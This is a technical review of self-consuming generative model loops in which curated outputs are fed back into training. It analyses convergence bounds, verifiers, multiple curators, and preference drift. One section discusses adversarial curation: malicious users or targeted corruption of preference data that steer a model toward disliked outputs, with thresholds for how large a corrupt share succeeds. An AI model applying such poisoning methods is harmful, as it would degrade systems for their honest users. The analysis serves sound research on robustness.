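The proof adds up the effects of successive rounds. An error of size e changes any curation weight by at most Ke/2. Only a share 1 − α of the training data depends on the weights, and total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. One round therefore adds at most ρe/4 to the distance. Each round also multiplies the distance left from earlier rounds by at most ρ. The total is therefore at most (ρe/4)(1 + ρ + ρ² + …), which equals the bound.

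With pools of four and 80 per cent reference data, ρ is 0.8 and the bound equals e, so an error of 0.01 can move the model by at most 0.01, however long the loop runs. If the reference contains C and D equally often, the swap moves the limit by about 0.0009. The bound adds nothing for large errors, because two models that share 80 per cent of their training distribution cannot be more than 0.2 apart. With 76 per cent reference data, close to the threshold, the bound rises to 6e.

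For very large pools, Theorem 5.4 proves that the largest distance over all rounds goes to zero as e does, if the condition for an explicit limit also holds for all slightly altered rewards. Any positive α meets this condition when there are finitely many outputs and the reference can produce all of them.

The theorem gives no rate, and a small error can still have a large effect when α is small. For C and D, with equal shares in the reference data, the swap moves the large-pool limit by 0.005 when α is 1/2. When α is 0.01, C's share falls from 71 to 29 per cent.

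### A narrow definition of "superalignment"

The paper uses these results to claim that loops with reference data achieve "superalignment", which it defines by two conditions. The average utility must stay at least a fixed amount above its initial level in every later round. And as the error in the reward shrinks to zero, the largest total variation distance it causes in any round must shrink to zero too.

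The word usually refers to the much harder problem of aligning AI systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The paper's introduction links it to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. But the formal definition does not involve the abilities of the model or its supervisors.

Superalignment also requires very little improvement. With 99 per cent reference data and very large pools, the toy model's mean exp r would rise only from 1.600 to about 1.605, and the loop would still count as superaligned. Utility here means whatever reward the theory takes as correct, so a curator who consistently preferred persuasive falsehoods could achieve superalignment with respect to that preference. "Improvement with stability under small reward errors" would be a more accurate name.

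### Deliberately misleading choices

So far every choice has contained the same error. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop in which only some of the choices are corrupt. They imagine a company that pays people to pick outputs on a rival's platform that ordinary users would not want. In each round, malicious users make a fraction φ of the choices according to their own reward m(x), and honest users make the rest according to r(x). In the large-pool limit the curation weight is

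H(x) = (1 − φ) exp r(x)/E[exp r] + φ exp m(x)/E[exp m].

The change in the mean of the true exp r is then

(1 − φ) Var(exp r)/E[exp r] + φ Cov(exp r, exp m)/E[exp m].

If the covariance is positive, the malicious users tend to pick outputs that honest users also like, and the mean still rises. If it is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee convergence to the highest reward, although the honest users' choices may still outweigh the malicious ones.

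Suppose the malicious users reverse the order of the toy model's pictures, so that exp m is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The covariance of exp r and exp m is −0.96 at the start, but the mean of exp r still rises in the first round as long as φ is below 63 per cent. The long-run threshold is lower. When C makes up nearly all of the output, A's weight is (1 − φ)/4 + 4φ, which is below 1 only if φ is below 20 per cent. With 10 per cent malicious choices, the loop still ends at "always C", but with 30 per cent it settles at 83 per cent C and 17 per cent A.

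More extreme malicious preferences lower the threshold in the large-pool limit, where a rare picture's weight can grow without bound. Small pools prevent that growth because choosing from a pool of K pictures can make a picture at most K times as common in one round. With pools of four, malicious users who make fewer than 12.5 per cent of the choices cannot keep A or B from disappearing once C dominates, whatever they prefer.

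Wei and Zhang also state bounds for finite pools, but they wrongly assume in the proof that a certain product has the same sign in every pool. With finite pools, positive covariance between exp r and exp m does not guarantee that malicious choices raise the mean of exp r. For example, three equally likely outputs could have exp r values of 2, 1 and 1.6 and exp m values of 1, 3 and 100. The covariance is positive, but with pools of two, malicious choices lower the mean of exp r by 0.036, and the overall mean falls if more than about 61 per cent of choices are malicious. The mean cannot fall if m never ranks two outputs in the opposite order to r.

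When retraining includes reference data, the model's mean exp r minus the reference's follows the same rule as before. Each round adds the gain or loss from selection to this difference, then multiplies the result by 1 − α. If corrupt selection lowers the mean, the reference data makes the loss smaller but cannot turn it into a gain.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Wei and Zhang tested corrupted selection on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The true reward depended only on the class that an image classifier assigned to a picture, from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each round the diffusion model generated 50,000 images, and a reward model trained on pairwise preferences selected 25,000 of them for retraining. They ran the experiment with all preferences correct, with 20 per cent of the pairs corrupted at random, and with 20 per cent corrupted in a targeted way.

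| Preferences | Average true reward | Classes that became common |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Airplanes above all |
| 20% corrupted at random | Varied between runs | Still a fair share of airplanes and automobiles |
| 20% corrupted by targeting | Fell steadily | Disliked classes such as horses and ships |

After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with correct preferences and between 5.47 and 5.65 with several kinds of targeted corruption. Equal class shares would give 5.5, so the targeted corruption removed almost all of the first round's improvement. In a similar experiment with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the model also shifted towards disliked classes. Image quality did not decline noticeably, so checking quality alone would have missed the change.

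In the theory, 20 per cent malicious users make 20 per cent of the choices, but in the experiment the corrupted comparisons changed the reward model, which was then used to make all the choices. The targeted result is therefore closer to a loop with a wrong reward than to one with φ = 0.2, and it does not show that a fifth of users could reverse the outcome by picking images themselves.

Random corruption should do less harm. If the better picture wins a comparison with probability P, reversing 20 per cent of the results at random changes that probability to 0.2 + 0.6P, which is above one half whenever P is. With enough comparisons, the reward model would still learn the correct order. However, the average reward fell gradually in one of the random runs, probably because of errors in fitting the reward model or retraining the generator.

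Wei and Zhang then mixed real images with the targeted selection in several proportions. The class shares moved back towards those of the real data, but the model did not come to favour the classes that users preferred. The theory predicts this, since real images provide information only about the original distribution. Filtering out unusual choices might also help, but Wei and Zhang warn that it could discard the genuine preferences of minority groups.

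### A verifier with imperfect knowledge

Many developers select data with a verifier that only accepts or rejects outputs. Yi and colleagues study what happens when such a verifier is wrong. In the linear regression setting from the discussion of finite samples, the fitted weights converge to θ_c, the centre of the verifier's knowledge, if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The remaining error is the distance between θ_c and the true weights θ*.

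Yi and colleagues analyze a one-dimensional example in their appendix. The model draws numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, the verifier accepts those between a and b, and the average of the accepted numbers becomes the next model's mean. They prove that the mean converges to the midpoint (a + b)/2.

Suppose the true mean is 0 and the verifier accepts numbers between −1 and 2. If the first estimate is −0.5, the next rounds with very large samples give about −0.01, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.42, and the limit is 0.5, the midpoint of the range. The first round removes nearly all of the error, but later rounds bring it back with the opposite sign, even though the true mean lies within the accepted range. A narrower range with the same midpoint would speed up convergence without changing the limit. If the verifier had only an upper bound, the estimate would decrease towards minus infinity.

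The mean keeps moving only because each new model adds noise. Under the Luce rule with exact retraining, a curator who liked all numbers between −1 and 2 equally and strongly disliked the rest would cut off the initial distribution outside that range and leave its shape inside the range unchanged. If the model started with the correct mean of 0, the mean would move to 0.23 and stay there.

Yi and colleagues study a verifier that judges each output on its own, whereas the Bradley-Terry results cover selection among candidates. Their theorem allows for finite samples but covers only linear regression. They measure success by the distance to a true parameter θ*, which separates what the verifier accepts from what is correct. When θ_c = θ*, retraining can keep improving the model. A slightly wrong verifier can help at first by reducing the random error from a small initial dataset, but the gains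 later stop or reverse. A badly wrong verifier makes the model worse than at the start.

In a 60-round simulation with θ_c at a distance of 1 from θ*, the estimate converged to θ_c, and did so faster with a stricter verifier. In the same paper's experiment with handwritten digits, weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, made image quality plateau earlier or even decline.

An imperfect verifier can still help in a single round. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained transformers on synthetic solutions to arithmetic problems and rated selection on a scale where 0.5 was no better than random and 1 was perfect. Even with 10 million unverified samples, 50 times the original training set, the trained model was worse than the one that generated them. With that many samples, selection rated about 0.6 was enough for the trained model to outperform the generator.

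A perfect verifier does not guarantee a perfect model either. Sheen and Zhou consider training that updates only some of a regression's weights and freezes the others, as many cheap fine-tuning methods do. Errors in the frozen weights affect which answers pass the check, and so distort the updated weights as well. However strict the verifier is, a fraction of roughly

(f/(nv + f))²

of the updated weights' initial error remains, up to constant factors, where f is the number of frozen weights, n the number of original real examples and v the variance of the noise added to generated answers. With f = 50, n = 1,000 and v = 0.05, that is about a quarter. If training updates all the weights, f is zero and this obstacle disappears.

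In the regression of Yi and colleagues, the output noise stays fixed. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) instead refit both the mean and variance of a normal distribution in each round in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Their motivating case is an institution, such as a hospital, that can compare synthetic records only with those of its own patients. The verifier keeps the samples closest to a local target, and each new model trains on these together with all earlier data, including the original real data. They prove that the mean converges to the target and the variance to zero if the model starts close enough to the target for selection to keep pulling it there.

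Keeping all earlier data prevents collapse in this setting when there is no selection, but it fails under selection because the real data's share of the training set shrinks. If each round adds as many samples as there were real examples at the start, that share is 1/(t + 1) after t rounds, whereas a fixed reference share stays at α. Accumulation still slows the collapse. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance falls at least as fast as some negative power of t, and their simulations show a rapid early drop followed by a long, slow decline. When several institutions built a shared reference without exchanging their raw data, their models lost less diversity.

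## Several curators with different preferences

In the loop with malicious users, two kinds of curator each made a share of the choices. Curators can also select in sequence, with one choosing from the outputs the other has kept. In the large-pool limit, sharing the choices averages the curators' exponential tilts, while selecting in sequence multiplies them.

Suppose curator i makes a fraction qᵢ of the choices and judges the whole pool by the reward rᵢ. As with malicious users, the combined curation weight W(x) averages the curators' own weights in proportion to their shares. With very large pools it is

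W(x) = q₁ exp r₁(x)/E[exp r₁] + q₂ exp r₂(x)/E[exp r₂].

If the model trains on outputs that pass both curators in turn, each round instead multiplies p(x) by exp(r₁(x) + r₂(x)) and rescales. A new example with three pictures shows the difference. One of the pictures, C, is a compromise that both curators rate equally.

| Picture | exp r₁ | exp r₂ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
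| B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| C | c | c | c | c² |

A single average utility can summarise the noisy raters in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, but not curators who divide the choices among themselves, because the weight of A then depends on how well the model already serves each curator. If the model rarely produces anything curator 1 likes, E[exp r₁] is small and A gains a lot.

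### How two favourites can survive

Falahati and colleagues study shared choices with two rewards. They define each curator's basin as the set of outputs whose reward is within ε of that curator's maximum. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the basins do not overlap, and that the initial model can produce outputs in both. They also assume that each curator rates the other's basin well below their own, by a gap Δᵢ, and that in every round W(x) stays below some constant ρ < 1 for all outputs outside the basins.

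The condition on ρ makes the probability outside the basins shrink geometrically. How the basins then divide the output depends on leakage, the support that a curator gives to the other's basin. The leakage factor is κᵢ = exp(−(Δᵢ − 2ε)), which for A and B is 1/4 in both directions when ε is negligible. Let a be the share of the first basin. Once other outputs are negligible, curator 1 picks from this basin with probability at least a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)), so

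next a ≥ q₁ a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)).

The right-hand side is larger than a whenever a is below (q₁ − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁), so a basin that has become too small grows again. The same argument for the other basin gives the long-run bounds

(q₁ − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q₁/(1 − κ₂),

provided that q₁ lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂. If curator 1 makes 70 per cent of the choices between A and B, A ends up with between 60 and 93 per cent of the output. As leakage vanishes, a approaches q₁. The result extends to any finite number of curators, whose basins then receive shares close to their shares of the choices.

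When the model can produce only A and B, one can solve for the share exactly:

a = q₁/(1 − κ₂) − (1 − q₁)κ₁/(1 − κ₁),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond that range. With q₁ = 0.7, A gets 83 per cent. Leakage therefore favours the majority, and at q₁ = 0.8 B disappears altogether. In a simulation by Falahati and colleagues with little leakage, the effect was slight: a curator with 90 per cent of the choices ended up with 91.0 per cent of the output.

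As long as both basins keep some probability, the variance of each reward stays positive, unlike in a loop with a single curator. But each curator likes this mixture less than they would like their preferred pictures alone. In an even mixture of A and B, half of the pictures are ones that curator 1 likes least.

### The same update as an investment rule

The bounds describe where the probability can go, but not what the loop maximises. For a finite list of outputs, an older algorithm supplies the answer. Cover (1984), in *An algorithm for maximizing expected log investment return*, considered an investor who divides money among stocks. If bⱼ is the fraction invested in stock j, and Xⱼ is the random factor by which that stock multiplies its value, the algorithm replaces bⱼ with

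E[bⱼXⱼ / (b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …)],

the share of the portfolio that stock j is expected to hold after one period. Repeating this leads to the portfolio with the highest expected log return.

To recover the retraining loop, let the stocks be outputs and the portfolio fractions their probabilities. Drawing a curator corresponds to drawing a state of the market, and the growth factor of output x under curator i is exp rᵢ(x). The portfolio's total growth in that state is E_p[exp rᵢ], so Cover's rule is exactly the large-pool update. The loop therefore climbs

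G(p) = q₁ log E_p[exp r₁] + q₂ log E_p[exp r₂],

with one more term for each further curator.

The increase follows from a short calculation. Let πᵢ be the distribution of curator i's picks. After a round, E[exp rᵢ] has grown by a factor equal to the average of W under πᵢ. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the πᵢ, weighted by qᵢ, add up to the new model. Hence

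G(pₜ₊₁) − G(pₜ) ≥ average of log W under pₜ₊₁ = KL(pₜ₊₁||pₜ).

The same inequality shows that each round reduces the KL divergence from any maximiser p* to the current model by at least G(p*) − G(pₜ). Adding up the rounds gives

G(p*) − G(pₜ) ≤ KL(p*||p₀)/t,

and the loop converges to a maximiser if the initial model can produce every output. This is stronger than the convergence result of Falahati and colleagues, which describes the possible limits of subsequences of the loop. It also does not need separate basins or a bound on the weights outside them, though it covers only finite lists of outputs.

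The loop preserves variety because of the logarithm. An investor who maximises expected log return avoids portfolios that do very badly in any state of the market. Similarly, G falls steeply when the model produces almost nothing that one of the curators likes.

### When a compromise replaces the favourites

At a maximum of G, the weight W is 1 for every output the model produces and at most 1 for every other output. We can use this condition to test whether the compromise C survives when the curators have equal shares of the choices. In an even mixture of A and B, both averages of exp r are 2.5, so the weight of C is c/2.5.

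For c = 2 the weight is 0.8, and the mixture of A and B survives. If all three pictures start out equally likely, C falls from 33 per cent of the output to 5 per cent after ten rounds and 0.6 per cent after twenty. For c = 3 the weight is 1.2, and C rises to 76 per cent after ten rounds and 95 per cent after twenty. In a model that always produces C, the weights of A and B are both 2.5/3, or 0.83, so neither can return, and the loop collapses onto C, which is neither curator's favourite.

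When c is exactly 2.5, C and an even mixture of A and B do equally well, and the final proportions depend on the initial ones.

If each curator gives almost no value to the other's favourite, the compromise C wins only if its exp r is more than half that of the favourites, which means its reward must be within log 2, or about 0.69, of each curator's maximum. With m curators who have equal shares and separate favourites, the margin is log m, so an output that ten curators all like fairly well can win with a reward 2.3 below that of their favourites.

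The condition on ρ in the two-basin theorem excludes such compromises. The condition must hold in every round, so an output can violate it in the first round and still disappear. Violating it therefore does not always make an output another basin supported by several rewards, contrary to what Falahati and colleagues say. Suppose c = 2 and 85 per cent of the initial output is a fourth picture with exp r = 1 for both curators, while A, B and C each start at 5 per cent. C's weight is 1.67 in the first round, but it falls below 1 as A and B become more common, and C eventually disappears. For a finite list of outputs, it is enough to test the weights at the final mixture.

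Dividing the choices among several curators also does not preserve variety if they all share a favourite output. Each term of G is then at its maximum when the model produces only shared favourites, so the loop converges on them, as it would with a single curator.

### The Nash bargaining result and its limits

Falahati and colleagues interpret the final mixture as a fair compromise. In a bargaining problem, each party has a utility for every possible agreement and a disagreement point, which is the utility it gets if the parties don't agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects the party's influence.

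They consider mixtures with a share α from the first basin and 1 − α from the second. Each curator's utility is the mean reward, and the disagreement point is the mean reward from the other's basin alone. Curator 1's gain is then proportional to α and curator 2's to 1 − α, so the weighted product is proportional to

α^q₁ (1 − α)^(1−q₁),

which peaks at α = q₁. When leakage vanishes and all outputs in a basin have the same rewards, the loop ends at this mixture.

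The theorem compares only mixtures of the two basins, but both curators may prefer something else. Suppose exp r is 100 for a curator's own favourite, 1 for the other's, and 40 for a compromise. Each curator's mean reward is 2.30 under an even mixture of the favourites, and 3.69 if the model always produces the compromise. Bargaining over all possible models would therefore reject the mixture. The loop keeps it because the mixture's mean exp r is 50.5, which gives the compromise a weight of only 40/50.5, or 0.79.

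The discrepancy arises because the loop averages exp r, whereas the bargaining theorem averages r. An even chance of exp r being 100 or 1 gives a higher average exp r than a certain 40, but a lower average r. G does have a bargaining interpretation that is not restricted to two basins. It is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product in which curator i's utility is E_p[exp rᵢ] and the disagreement point is zero. But this utility describes curators who would accept large risks for a chance at their favourite, and it is less clear why the resulting outcome should count as fair.

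### Small pools favour the majority

The two-basin results apply to very large pools, and the error bound that Falahati and colleagues proved for finite pools gives little information about pools of two or four.

When curators choose between two outputs at a time, each output's weight depends only on its average chance of winning a comparison. Suppose curator 1 makes 60 per cent of the choices between A and B and picks A with probability 0.8, while curator 2 makes the rest and picks A with probability 0.2. A then wins a comparison with B with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. This probability stays above one half however common A already is, so A eventually makes up all of the output. If each curator made half the choices, A would win exactly half the time, and selection would not change the proportions.

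Larger pools help rare favourites because a curator can choose a favourite even if the pool contains only one copy. If one curator always picks it when it appears, and the other never does when there is an alternative, its weight when rare is about K times the first curator's share of the choices. The table gives the share a curator needs for a rare favourite to grow, both in the example with A and B and when curators always pick their own favourite if it is available.

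| Pool size K | Share needed, exp r of 4 and 1 | Share needed, always picks own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 25% |
| 20 | 23% | 5% |
| Large-pool limit | 20% | Any positive share |

A minority above the threshold can still get less than its share of the output. When curators always pick their own favourite from pools of four, a 30 per cent minority ends up with 12 per cent of the output. On a platform where users choose among four pictures, sharing the choices would therefore protect large minorities much better than small ones.

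### Experiments with several rewards

Falahati and colleagues first tested shared choices on points in the plane. Each curator preferred points close to one of two centres, and the reward was minus the squared distance. The initial model was a normal distribution halfway between the centres. With one curator, the model shrank to a small region, but with two it kept a cluster near each centre. The cluster sizes followed q₁. The design made this outcome easier, because after ten rounds the model became a mixture of exactly two normal distributions.

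When they moved the centres closer together, the reward variance dropped sharply at a distance of about 2, and the clusters merged. The exact large-pool loop behaves similarly. If the model produces only the midpoint and the centres are d apart, a point at distance y from the midpoint along the line between them has weight

W(y) = exp(−y²) (exp(dy) + exp(−dy))/2.

For small y, the weight is about 1 + (d²/2 − 1)y². Points near y = 0 can therefore gain probability if d exceeds √2 (about 1.41), while for smaller d the weight never exceeds 1. As d increases past √2, the clusters separate gradually. On a fine grid of points, they would be 0.83 apart at d = 1.5 and 1.92 apart at d = 2. The variance of each reward would rise from 0.38 to 3.7 over the same range, so a visible change near d = 2 fits the theory well.

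The evidence on speed is less clear. According to the paper's text, the log probability outside the basins falls by about 1.3 per round at distance 2 and 13.6 at distance 8, but its table gives a fall of 0.57 to 0.59 at all distances.

The main image test used the CIFAR-10 set-up of Ferbach and colleagues, with 25 rounds of retraining. Each reward favoured one image class, and the curators had equal shares of the choices. The table compares the measured class entropy with the value expected if only the favoured classes remained, in equal proportions.

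| Number of preferences | Class entropy | Expected entropy | FID | Variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.098 | 0.693 | 77.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.357 | 1.099 | 64.2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 1.386 | 44.5 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.687 | 1.609 | 35.9 | 0.85 |

More preferences preserved more variety. FID fell partly because the real images come from all ten classes, so a model that produces five classes matches them better than one that produces only one. The entropy with two preferences is too high for a model that produces only two classes, so the network must have kept producing other classes. The variance within classes is also higher than the theory suggests. Each curator still favours the clearest examples of their own class, so adding a curator for another class should not preserve much variety among airplanes, for example.

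One result for unequal shares conflicts with the theory. When one of two preferences made 30 per cent of the choices, the class entropy was 0.036, which for two classes means that one made up less than 1 per cent of the output. With little leakage and large pools, the expected shares are 70 and 30 per cent, with an entropy of 0.611. At a 40 per cent share the measured entropy was 0.791, so the minority class apparently survived. Pools of three could explain the difference, because a preference would then need about a third of the choices for its class to survive. But the pools probably held about 20 pictures, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 runs, and a 5 per cent share should then be enough. Errors in retraining may have favoured the class that was already more common.

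A further test replaced the classifier with three reward models trained on human judgements of pictures. FID rose to 60–72 with one reward, 52–58 with two, and about 44 with all three. This is evidence that using several rewards also helps when none of them explicitly specifies a class.

The first language test used a small version of GPT-2 and rewarded texts for being close to one of two target lengths. Over 20 rounds, the entropy of the text lengths stayed higher when the targets were further apart. Falahati and colleagues read this as support for their theory, but under the exact large-pool loop the entropy should end at 0.69 however far apart the targets are. Every length between the targets has a weight below 1 in an even mixture of the two, so half of the texts should end up at each target. The increase with distance therefore probably comes from imperfect retraining, which spreads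 the lengths around and between the targets.

A test closer to RLHF retrained the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds with a helpfulness reward, a safety reward, or both in equal shares. Selecting for only one reward made the other worse, while selecting for both equally kept both at competitive levels. About 60 per cent of the two-word sequences in the balanced loop's outputs were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent for the loops with one reward. But average rewards don't show whether individual answers were both helpful and safe. A loop that preserves each curator's favourites could plausibly produce a mixture of helpful but unsafe answers and safe but useless ones, and that mixture could also have acceptable averages.

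### Curators who take turns

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a developer, called the owner, and the users of the model, called the public. In each round the owner selects outputs and trains a new model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and these picks join the dataset for later rounds. The rewards r_O and r_P are continuous and fixed, and the paper distinguishes three cases:

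| Favourites of owner and public | Limit according to the paper |
|---|---|
| The same | Initial model restricted to the common favourites |
| Different, but overlapping | Initial model restricted to the overlap |
| Entirely separate | The owner's favourites that the public likes best |

The paper's formal update is pₜ₊₁ = pₜ H_O, with H_O the owner's curation weight. The public's picks do not appear in it. Taken literally, it describes a loop with a single curator, which ends at all of the owner's favourites, whatever the public likes. For the public to have an effect, the owner must select from the public's earlier picks. In the large-pool limit the model after t complete rounds is then proportional to

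p₀(x) exp(t (r_O(x) + r_P(x))),

so the loop converges on the outputs with the highest sum of rewards.

This confirms the results for identical and overlapping favourites. An output that both curators rate highest also has the highest sum of ratings, and no other output can match it. Outputs that only one curator rates highest therefore disappear, which *The Alignment Game* calls a "lowest common denominator" effect.

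When the favourites are separate, the output with the highest sum need not be one of the owner's favourites. In the example with c = 3, if curator 1 is the owner, the paper's theorem implies that the loop ends at A, the owner's only favourite. But each complete round multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 4 and that of C by 9 before rescaling. If all three start out equally likely, C makes up 97 per cent of the output after five rounds. The theorem also fails with small pools. With pools of two, if the model almost always produces A, a rare C would have weights of about 0.86 and 1.5 in the two stages, so its share would grow by 29 per cent per round.

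The owner-first result therefore needs an assumption that gives the owner priority. One sufficient assumption is that the gap between r_O* and the owner's reward for any other output exceeds the range of r_P, so the owner loses more by leaving their favourites than the public could gain. If exp r_O for A were 40 instead of 4, A's product would be 40 and the loop would end at A. When outputs vary continuously, there is usually no such gap, because the owner likes some other outputs almost as much as their favourites. The result then requires either that the owner's selection be overwhelmingly sharper than the public's or that the public decide only between outputs the owner likes equally.

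The compromise C can also win with a lower c when curators take turns than when they share the choices. If they take turns, C wins when c² exceeds 4, meaning c exceeds 2, whereas c must exceed 2.5 if they share the choices. For c = 2.25, taking turns therefore leads to C, while sharing the choices equally leads to a mixture of A and B.

### Evidence for the owner's advantage

The experiments in *The Alignment Game* seem to support the owner-first result. In one, the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle of radius 1, and the circles' centres were 3 apart. After 100 rounds the points lay in the part of the owner's circle closest to the public's. But the sum of rewards is equally high at two points, one on the edge of each circle, so an exact loop would favour neither side.

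When the model was measured could explain the difference. Suppose the dataset contained both points equally often. With the selection strength in the experiment, the owner's turn would multiply the odds of the owner's point by about 400, and the public's turn would reverse this. A model measured right after the owner's turn would look as if it were controlled almost entirely by the owner. The experiment also kept its 1,000 original points, which still made up a sixth of the dataset at the end, so the owner always had other points to choose from.

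A second experiment retrained GPT-2 with preferences about the number of words. When the owner and the public had separate preferences, the average length settled at around four words. The set-up gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words and the public's as five to six, but the results caption gives the owner's range as three to four. If the caption is right, four words is the length in the owner's range closest to the public's, as the theorem predicts. If the set-up is right, four words is a compromise between the two ranges, which is more consistent with a sum of rewards.

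*Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026), a master's thesis, covers both ways of combining curators and concludes that the order of selection plays a critical role. The order matters if the public's picks never return to the owner, or if one side can exclude outputs completely before the other side chooses. In the exact alternating loop, changing the order only shifts an endless sequence of turns by one step. With very large pools, the model after each complete round is the same in either order.

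In the exact loop, both sides also have a reason to exaggerate their rewards. *The Alignment Game* proves that neither side can gain by reporting a false reward, but that result also depends on the owner's priority. With c = 3 and honest rewards, the loop ends at C, which the owner values at log 3. If the owner selects as if exp r_O for A were 40, the loop ends at A, which the owner values at log 4.

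### The impossibility theorem

*The Alignment Game* also claims that no recursive mechanism based on Bradley-Terry choices can have all of the following properties when the two sides have different favourites:

- Full coverage: outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a positive share.
- Symmetric influence: exchanging the two reward functions leaves the final model unchanged.
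- Independence from the start: all initial models that can produce every output lead to the same final model.

When curators take turns selecting from large pools, full coverage is incompatible with independence from the initial distribution, whether or not the two sides have equal influence. Full coverage requires some of the owner's favourite outputs and some of the public's to tie for the highest sum of rewards. Tied outputs keep their initial relative proportions, so the outcome depends on the initial distribution.

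Sharing the choices is a counterexample to the broader claim. Suppose the model produces only A and B, and each curator makes half of the choices from large pools. If A starts at 90 per cent, its share falls to 83, 75, 68, 62 and 58 per cent over the first five rounds and approaches 50, as it does from any other start that includes both pictures. The loop has all three properties, since both favourites remain and exchanging the curators changes nothing.

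The counterexample works for any pool of three or more. With pairs, A and B keep their starting proportions, so the outcome depends on the starting distribution. The impossibility therefore comes from the particular way of combining the curators and the pool size, rather than from Bradley-Terry choice or repeated retraining in general.

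## Preferences shaped by the model, and models trained on each other

The curators discussed so far keep the same reward from round to round. But if people come to like what they see, the model's outputs also change the reward used to select its training data. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' opinions, and they model such shifts together with retraining.

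### Preferences that drift towards the model

They describe each output x by a feature vector φ(x) of length 1. For a picture, the features might be the probabilities a classifier gives to each class, rescaled. The users' preferences at round t are another vector, wₜ, of length at most 1. The reward is

rₜ(x) = τ ⟨wₜ, φ(x)⟩,

where the inner product ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and τ sets how sharply users choose. After each retraining, preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

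wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) wₜ + β E[φ(x)].

Suppose a model produces only sunsets, with features (1, 0), and portraits, with features (0, 1). At first, 90 per cent of its outputs are sunsets, but users mildly prefer portraits, so w₀ = (0.4, 0.6). With τ = 1 and very large pools, the share of sunsets changes as follows.

| Adaptation rate β | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed preferences) | 77% | 55% | 14% | Always portraits |
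| 0.01 | 78% | 64% | 34% | Always portraits |
| 0.1 | 89% | 97% | over 99.9% | Always sunsets |

Selection makes portraits more common as long as users prefer them, but exposure to sunsets weakens that preference. With β = 0.1, users prefer sunsets after the third round, when sunsets still make up 87 per cent of the output. From then on, selection and exposure both favour sunsets.

### Every output can be an end state

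With a fixed reward and no reference data, a loop that always produced a low-rated picture was at an unstable fixed point. Drifting preferences can make such a point stable. If the model only ever produces x, whichever output x is, preferences converge to φ(x). Users with these preferences rate x above everything with different features, because the inner product of two different vectors of length 1 is always below 1.

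Wei and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that any single output, paired with its own features as the preference vector, is an equilibrium. They show in Theorem 3.3 that the loop converges to this equilibrium at a geometric rate if the model and the preferences both start close enough to it and no other output has the same features. When several outputs share features, users cannot tell them apart, and any mixture of them is also an equilibrium. A generator whose features record only a picture's class would therefore settle on a class rather than a single picture.

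The theorem requires a large initial advantage. If all outputs have features at right angles to each other, the preference vector must start within 0.25 of the winner's features. The winner must also make up more than 87.5 per cent of the initial output with very large pools, or more than 95 per cent with pairs and τ = 1. The sunsets in the example win from well outside this range, so the theorem shows that lock-in happens but not how easily. It also does not show whether every loop ends at a single output. An even mixture of sunsets and portraits with w = (0.5, 0.5) is another equilibrium, though a slight imbalance would grow.

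### Whose preferences the loop satisfies

In the run with β = 0.1, the users' preferences end at (1, 0), and every output of the final model earns the highest possible reward of 1 under those preferences. But the mean reward measured by the users' original preferences falls from 0.42 to 0.40, while a model that always produced portraits would have earned 0.60.

The loop therefore converges to the curator's final preferences, but not to the original ones. It would match the final preferences whichever picture had won, because the preferences also converge to the model. High satisfaction at the end is not enough to tell whether the model adapted to its users or the users adapted to the model. To find out, one would need a record of what the users liked beforehand, or the judgement of people who had not used the model.

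These conclusions depend on the drift rule, in which exposure always makes people like something more. Users who grew tired of sunsets would push the model away from generating them. The rule also gives the whole population a single preference vector and leaves out all influences on taste other than this model.

### How much reference data gives a single limit

With a fixed reward, finitely many outputs and very large pools, any positive share of reference data that covers all of them leads to a single limit. Drifting preferences remove that guarantee. Wei and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.9 that the model and the preferences converge to one joint limit from every start if the reference share α satisfies

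(1 − α)(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ}.

L_p limits how much selection can magnify a difference between two models, and L_w limits how much a difference in preferences can change the selection. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so more than 99.72 per cent of the training data must be reference data. At τ = 5, the value used in most of the experiments, only about one part in ten billion may be curated data. Under that limit, a training set of 5,000 images could not include even one curated image, yet the experiments with reference data used curated shares of 10 to 80 per cent.

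Most of this strictness comes from rough constants. For finite pools, K can replace L_p, by the earlier argument that paired the draws of two models. If the preference vector changes by a distance d, each reward changes by at most τd, which moves the choice probabilities within any pool by at most τd/2 in total variation distance. L_w can therefore be τ/2, and the same proof then requires only that 1 − α < 1/(K + τ).

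One can calculate the threshold for an idealised version of the CIFAR-10 experiments, with ten classes whose features are at right angles, reference data that contains all classes equally, and very large pools. In this case, an equilibrium other than the even mixture exists only if the reference share is below the value in the last row.

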